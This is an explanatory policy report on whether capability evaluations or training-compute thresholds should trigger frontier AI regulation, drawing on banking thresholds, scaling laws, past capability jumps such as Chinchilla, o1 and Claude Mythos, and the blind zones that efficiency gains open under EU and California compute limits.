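# Capability evaluations as a regulatory trigger for frontier AI, and whether they would catch a sudden jump

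## Triggers, scaling and testing: the background

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Governments that want to place extra duties on the companies building them, such as reporting, safety testing or protection against theft, need a rule for deciding which models those duties cover. Most laws so far base the rule on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The main alternative is to base the duties on measurements of what a model can do. Supporters of this approach often point to the possibility of a sudden jump. A better training method could make a model far more capable without adding to the operation count, and a law that relied on the count would not cover that model.

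### What a trigger does

A trigger is the condition that brings a model or its developer under an obligation. Banking law has a similar arrangement. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter rules. These banks had to go through stress tests run by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), hold assets they could sell quickly in a panic, and write a "living will", a plan for winding the bank down if it failed. The $50 billion threshold was the trigger, and Congress could have changed either the threshold or the obligations without changing the other.

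Congress was worried about systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure would spread through the financial system. A balance sheet doesn't show that risk directly, so size serves as a proxy. In December 2017 the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* described size as transparent and easy to measure, but imperfectly correlated with how complex a bank is and how much other firms depend on it. The report compared the banks just above and just below $50 billion and found no natural cut-off between them. For the largest international banks, regulators also compute a score from 12 indicators, but that score has no obvious dividing line either. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes that smaller banks may even be more likely to fail, because their risks are more concentrated.

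A sharp threshold also changes how firms close to it behave. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, counted 160 US banks within 5% below a regulatory size threshold and 128 within 5% above, though they caution that regulation is not the only possible explanation. Better evidence comes from a 2018 law and a 2019 regulation, which removed most of the duties at $50 billion and created new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, compared bank sizes before and after the change. They found that the cluster of banks just under $50 billion shrank, while a new one formed just under $100 billion and a fainter one under $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds.

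Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was below the $250 billion line. Under the older rules, a bank with more than $10 billion in foreign exposure had to meet the full liquidity requirement whatever its size. Silicon Valley Bank had passed that mark in 2020, but the new rules exempted it. The Federal Reserve later calculated that the bank would have been about $8 billion short of the full requirement in December 2022 and about $14 billion short two months later. According to Fortune (2023), the Federal Reserve concluded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

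Fixed thresholds also become outdated, since inflation makes a dollar threshold stricter every year. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the bank sizes at which tougher standards begin. By December, the Fed was considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

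Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list the features they want in a metric used as a regulatory trigger for AI. It should track the risk. Developers should be able to measure it cheaply, and outsiders should be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. It should be available before release, and preferably before training, so that precautions can be in place in time. It should also be hard to game, so that a developer cannot lower the number without also lowering the risk. They add that a good metric spares small firms, which training compute does because compute costs money.

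These aims conflict because the metrics closest to the risk tend to be the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore tie the choice of metric to how burdensome the obligation is. A crude metric can justify a duty to notify the government or run tests, while costly safeguards call for a more precise one.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a network with a very large number of numerical parameters that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting raw model has broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions.

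Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, train it on people's ratings of its responses and teach it to use tools. Most post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They put the compute used for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model. Those percentages predate the large reinforcement-learning runs behind recent models, so they are a poor guide to how much compute post-training uses today.

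Compute also matters after training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts and keep the best, which often improves results on hard problems. Two customers can therefore get quite different performance from the same model, depending on how much computation each pays for. The training count includes none of this compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a single request takes far less compute than a training run, although the total over all users of a popular system can be larger by several orders of magnitude.

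Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, if they ran constantly at full speed, which they do not in practice.

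Developers can also estimate the figure before training starts. A common approximation for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 10^25. The harder question is what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because downstream firms fine-tune the same model over and over. The EU's AI Act takes the wider view and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

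### Scaling laws, and what they leave out

Developers track pretraining with the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text. At each position in a sample of text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, calculated as e raised to the loss. Here it is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. To check whether the model has learned something general, developers measure the loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training.

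A scaling law is an observed regularity that links loss to the resources spent on training. In its simplest form it reads

L = (C/C₀)^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and C₀ and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. If a is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, which is why developers can train small models and extrapolate to a large one. Fuller versions add a constant for the part of text that no model could predict, and they treat parameters and data separately, since compute spent on a badly balanced run is partly wasted. The constants belong to a particular way of training. Change the method and the line can move.

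As models are scaled up, their abilities often don't improve as smoothly as their loss falls. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers call this emergence, but they disagree about how to interpret it. Critics argue that the apparent jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

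That criticism rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake on any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy per step completes it about 60% of the time. Steady progress on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. This explanation is of limited use to regulators, because harm usually depends on completing the whole task, as in a cyberattack. Forecasting the jump would require knowing in advance which steps to measure.

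Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Passages that involve a rare skill, such as finding flaws in a particular type of software, are a tiny share of the sample, so the model can improve greatly on them while the average hardly moves. Pretraining loss is also fixed before post-training, which changes what the model does with its knowledge. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and defend its use only as a first filter.

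### Tests of what a model can do

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models with one another and over time. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark no longer shows which is better, and researchers have to write a harder one.

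A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a specified harmful task or help a person do so. Some evaluations use benchmarks, while more demanding ones are closer to experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main developers, describes one such test in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Novices attempt a simulated sequence of the steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with access succeed. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

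A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, condenses the results of many benchmarks into one number for general capability. Epoch's index estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models, so it can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

### The argument in five premises

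The claim that capability evaluations should trigger regulation because they would catch a sudden jump depends on five premises.

1. **Capability jumps happen.** A capability jump is a rise in measured capability well above what the earlier trend predicted for that period. The concern here is with jumps that come from a scaling insight, a discovery that changes how much capability a given amount of compute buys. In the formula above, such a discovery would lower C₀ or raise a. If methods only ever improved at a steady rate, a regulator could cope by lowering the compute threshold on a schedule.

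2. **Compute thresholds miss them.** The new method has to produce a worrying model whose training compute stays under the legal line. This depends on who makes the discovery. A developer whose models are already far above the line remains covered however efficient its training becomes, while a small newcomer might not be.

3. **Evaluations register them.** Somebody must have written a test for the ability that jumped, the test must be hard enough to leave room at the top of the scale, and the testers must draw out what the model can really do. An evaluation designed around last year's threats may show nothing unusual.

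4. **They do so in time.** Detection delay is the time between a model gaining a capability and the trigger registering it. During that time the developer may already be using the model internally, or thieves may have copied it. Regulators can allow for the delay with a safety margin, acting at a score some way below the capability they fear, but a large enough jump clears the margin between one test and the next.

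5. **The scores are reliable enough to carry legal consequences.** Different testers should reach roughly the same result, and the developer should not be able to push it down. A company facing expensive duties has every reason to dispute the measurement. Banking law has a precedent: when US regulators designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important on the basis of a case-by-case assessment, a court struck the designation down, as the Congressional Research Service records.

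Someone can accept that jumps happen and that compute counts miss them, yet doubt that evaluations are the remedy, since a test may be just as likely to miss a new ability. Someone can also trust evaluations as a source of information but reject them as a trigger, because a noisy score may be good enough to help an official decide where to look next but too weak to justify stopping a release.

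## What a scaling insight is, and how large past jumps were

A scaling insight can change either parameter of the scaling law L = (C/C₀)^(−a), or it can add an input that the formula leaves out. A constant-factor gain lowers C₀, which reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss by the same proportion. A steeper curve has a higher exponent a, so each increase in compute reduces loss by more. A new input gives developers something else to scale, such as reinforcement learning (RL) or the compute a model uses while it answers.

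### Three kinds of insight

If a better way of adjusting the parameters lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a run of 10^22 FLOP performs like an old run of 10^23, and one of 10^25 like an old run of 10^26. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by about 11% in both cases. A developer can measure a constant-factor gain like this on small, cheap models and expect it to hold on a large one.

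A steeper curve is harder to size up. Suppose a new method raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06. To put a value on it, ask how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

C_old / C = (C/C₀)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C/C₀)^0.2

where C is the compute the new method uses and C_old is what the old method would have needed. The ratio grows with the size of the run. In the table below, the loss at C₀ is 1.

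| Training compute | Loss, exponent 0.05 | Loss, exponent 0.06 | Extra compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 × C₀ | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.5 times |
| 10^4 × C₀ | 0.63 | 0.58 | 6.3 times |
| 10^6 × C₀ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 16 times |
| 10^8 × C₀ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 40 times |

A team that tested this method at only ten times C₀ would find it worth a factor of about 1.6, which looks like another minor improvement. If the method had a higher C₀ than the old one, it could do worse in small tests. The team might not learn how good the method was until a very large run.

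A new input can raise capability without shifting the pretraining curve. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models released about a year apart, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that index scores rise about half as fast as the overall trend even when pretraining loss stays the same.

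New inputs can produce fast progress for a while because developers start from a low base. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Increasing RL compute tenfold raises total compute by only about 9%. Another tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by about 80%. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. On this reasoning, a new input should speed up progress for a year or two, and then the pace should fall back closer to what it was before, unless researchers have found another input by then.

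### How fast methods improve in ordinary times

Whether a discovery counts as a jump depends on how much ordinary progress would have achieved in the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months and the sixteenfold gain in the table takes about a year and a half. Either would be a jump if it arrived in a single model rather than in small steps over that time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

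Small experiments give a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress since 2019 came from better training text and how much from better models. They took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained many combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to 12 times the compute, and better models to 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

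Patel and Han's result differs from Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate partly because Patel and Han left out post-training and could not use the labs' private methods. Scale may explain much of the rest, since they tested at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, since bigger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP would show little of that benefit.

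In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, to measure how much each contributed. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They found most of the remaining gain by comparing how performance improves with compute in the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer improved faster with compute, so its lead widened as training runs grew. Many of the other innovations they tested showed little such effect.

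These results suggest that a few large steps and many small constant-factor gains produced much of the long-run trend, but they don't show that those large steps felt sudden at the time. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, when training runs were tiny by today's standards, and its advantage grew over the following years as labs bought more compute.

### Chinchilla

The clearest past example of a scaling insight is the finding behind Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, described in March 2022. At the time, developers put most of any extra compute into making models larger. DeepMind trained more than 400 small models with different combinations of size and data, and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

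DeepMind then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Approximating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so the budgets were similar. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, against 60% for Gopher.

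Chinchilla resembles two of the three kinds. For any single run, the benefit looks like a constant factor. But the earlier practice took developers further from the right balance of model size and training data as they used more compute, so correcting it helped more at larger scales, as a steeper curve would.

The measured size of the jump from Gopher to Chinchilla is uncertain. Epoch AI's index gives Gopher 104.0 (uncertainty range about 82 to 110) and Chinchilla 111.0 (about 90 to 116). The ranges are wide because few laboratories tested models of that period on the benchmarks the index now uses. Someone with only the index scores could not be sure that anything unusual had happened, so the case for Chinchilla rests on DeepMind's controlled comparison.

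### The reasoning models of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used RL to train it to work through a problem at length before answering, so the model used two new inputs, more RL and more compute at the time of use.

In Epoch's table, the highest score among models released by May 2024 is 132.3, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1-preview model scored 135.2, with a range of 129.7 to 139.7, so it is hard to distinguish from earlier models. The full version of o1, released in December, scored 142.3, so the best score had risen by ten points in about seven months.

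Epoch found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ivanov quotes Epoch's estimate of the recent pace as 16.6 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of just under 9. At the earlier pace, seven months would have brought about five points, so the full o1 was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

A comparison of two models can mislead, so Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked at whole trends using four measures. The first two were the Epoch index and the time horizon compiled by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

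They fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can always fit past data, so they judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line began higher and rose two to three times as fast. These results are consistent with a one-off jump combined with a lasting increase in pace. However, several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so progress could have sped up gradually instead.

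WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are ideal for RL because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. The best-documented jump may therefore have been limited to particular skills, and lawmakers concerned with biological weapons, for example, could not assume that the relevant skills improved as sharply.

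Estimates of the size of the change also vary. For METR's time horizon, Epoch found an acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on a later METR update, reports that the time horizon grew twice as fast among more recent models, doubling about every 3.5 months instead of about every 7. The timing is imprecise too. Epoch dates the break in its own index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

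### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a more recent candidate. It scored 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*), about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's (reference page *Epoch AI*).

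The natural comparison is Anthropic's own trend, which METR examined in October 2026 with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

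*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the faster trend at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. Two months of progress would add about 5 points at that pace, or 2.4 at half that pace. The 8-point gap is larger than either, and it put Anthropic about five months ahead of the slower trend.

Estimates of how much the underlying pace changed depend on where the analyst allows the trend line to break. METR's analysis rejected a jump with no change in slope. But dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fit the data well. This version is near the lower end of METR's range. Because it treats Mythos as a large one-off gain, it attributes less of the rise to a general acceleration.

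Outsiders cannot easily settle this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

It is also unclear whether a scaling insight caused the jump. Mythos belongs to a new family of models that is larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so some of the 8 points presumably came from size. Larger models normally take more compute to train, and a count of training operations would measure that increase.

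### The loss curves of 2026

The newest evidence comes from November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. Companies rarely release such data, and Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

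overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for one of the newest models. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among. The numbers are low because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

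METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models in the series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in the almost three years before the bend, OpenAI's loss hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch's index sped up during those years. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but the capability indexes seem not to have sped up with it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports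 that METR sees a break in the loss but no matching one in the indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI describes the set of held-out code as small. A small sample makes every score less certain, but because all the models were tested on the same text, some of that error should cancel out when comparing them.

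A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the loss figures more. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the published figures may not correct for it. If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 910 on the file. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01 per token. It therefore appears 0.10 worse, a larger difference than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

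If uncorrected, a tokenizer change like this would hide real progress in the early years, which would make the curve look too flat and inflate the ratio of seven. It could not explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so testing them on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and using one set rather than another made little difference to the results. This seems to weaken the objection, though open-weight models may not be a reliable guide to OpenAI's.

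Even if the bend is real, it need not reflect a new discovery. The LessWrong commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied these improvements all at once, along with the computing power it had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that month, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. The commenter doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

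The catch-up account is that OpenAI fell behind a moderately faster trend and then returned to it. This would make the acceleration much smaller. The fall from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026 averages roughly 0.04 a year, which is about twice the rate before the bend and a quarter of the rate after it.

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' losses are hard to compare because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the OpenAI data to address the simpler question of whether pretraining has stopped improving. The fall in loss in 2026 is good evidence that it has not, whatever caused the bend.

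### Jumps, or steady progress seen through sparse data?

Companies release models at intervals, so even steady progress looks like a series of steps. Epoch AI's record-holders from August 2025 to March 2026 were GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5 Pro at 150.3, Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. The steps range from 0.3 to 2.8 points, while the uncertainty range around most of the scores is four to six points wide. Over the seven months the record rose at about 15 points a year, close to the existing trend, so no single step needs a special explanation.

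The 2024 acceleration is harder to dismiss in this way. To check whether more frequent releases might have produced it, Epoch filled in a score for every day between releases, and its main conclusions held. The speed-up also lasted as more models came out, whereas one caused by a lucky measurement would have faded. But the three measures that agree all depend heavily on the same kinds of task, so they are not fully independent.

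The size of a jump also depends on whether it is measured across the whole industry or within a single developer. On Epoch's index, Chinchilla was 7 points above DeepMind's previous model but only 1 point above Megatron-Turing NLG, a much larger model that Microsoft and Nvidia had described two months earlier. Such leaps are hard to see in the industry-wide record because another company usually has a model close to the best.

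The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), applies the same point to recent years. When the index scores are split by company, the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If the two doublings had compounded, the industry would now be moving at four times its original pace, which it isn't. The obvious explanation is that both companies benefited from large-scale RL, Anthropic later than OpenAI. METR's explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up the research, which would make further acceleration more likely.

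A regulatory trigger places obligations on particular companies and models, so each developer's own record matters more than the industry's. Those records support the first premise reasonably well. Individual developers have moved ahead of their earlier trends, and new methods clearly caused this for Chinchilla and the reasoning models. Their role is less certain for Mythos and OpenAI's recent pretraining, where larger models or a backlog of work could explain much of the change.

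The jumps were also moderate. The full o1 was about seven months ahead of the industry's old trend, and Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's. No single model since 2022 has made anything like a leap of several years.

Future jumps could still be larger, because today's leading developers already have the hardware to benefit from a steeper scaling curve right away. When the transformer appeared, nobody had enough compute to exploit its full advantage, so the benefit arrived gradually over several years. If a developer training at a million times C₀ found a curve that was steeper by the amount shown in the table of exponents, it could get the whole sixteenfold gain in its next large run. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

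## What a compute threshold does when the curve shifts

How badly a scaling insight undermines a compute threshold depends on the size of the discovery and on where the law draws its line.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main laws and presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

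California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's definition does not list. A small model trained on text written by a large one could therefore have a much higher count in Europe than in California.

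New York's RAISE Act also uses a compute threshold of 10^26, as noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

The 10^26 threshold goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above that size, describe how they protected the model's parameters and share their safety test results. For models trained on DNA or RNA data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but the two states kept the 10^26 threshold.

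### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first filter available because, unlike better proxies for risk, it is easy to measure, known before training and open to outside checks. For example, a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total. Small accounting errors also matter little. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a 20% error equals less than two months of growth.

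Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. For a given model design and training algorithm, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which is presumably also safer. But this applies only while the methods stay fixed, and a scaling insight changes them. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves through the field's gradual progress, not through attempts to evade the law. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the regulator is left with the same unexamined model either way.

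### The blind zone

Call the threshold T. Legislators choose it because they expect models trained with at least T operations, using the methods of the day, to have capabilities worth examining. Suppose an insight then makes training k times as efficient. A run of C operations now produces the capability that used to take k × C, so the capability that worried the legislators appears whenever

k × C ≥ T, which is the same as C ≥ T/k

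But the law still applies only above T, so models trained with between T/k and T operations have the capability and go unexamined. If T is 10^26 and k is 10, this range runs from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

Ordinary progress opens the same gap more slowly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Regulators would have more time if slower estimates are right. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, and Patel and Han's small experiments imply slightly less than a doubling each year.

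| Estimate | Yearly gain | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, after one year | After two years | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 44 months |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. On the fastest of these estimates, the capability that required 10^26 FLOP that month requires about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

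Past jumps can be roughly converted into the same terms. If training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute (the operation count multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grew about 24-fold a year. The full version of o1 was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which at that pace equals about a sixfold increase in effective compute. Mythos was about five months ahead, equal to an increase of a little under fourfold. A jump like o1 would therefore open as wide a blind zone in one release as a year of ordinary progress in methods. For Mythos, the zone would be narrower than the fourfold figure suggests, since part of its lead presumably came from its size.

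With a steeper scaling curve, k depends on the size of the run. In the earlier example, where the exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the new method matches an old run of T at

C/C₀ = (T/C₀)^(5/6)

The blind zone widens as the threshold rises. If T is a million times C₀, the zone starts at 100,000 times C₀ and covers a factor of ten. If T is 100 million times C₀, it covers a factor of about 22. California's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's, so after a discovery of this kind its blind zone would be about one and a half times as wide.

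### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Until recently, it seemed that only smaller companies could fall into a blind zone and that leading developers were safely above it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to publishing the information but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

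Kaplan made the same disclosure in an essay that day and predicted that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still sees compute as vital because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it.

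McCandlish did not name the models. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the word "most" means Mythos and the related Fable models could have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less.

Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so if the new guess is right, the old one was at least three times too high. Training compute is hard for outsiders to estimate partly because a chip performs more operations per second when it works with less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed on older chips, and Nesov puts the gain at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin generation. Someone who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, could still get the total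 wrong by that factor. A cloud company checking a declared total would also need to know the number format.

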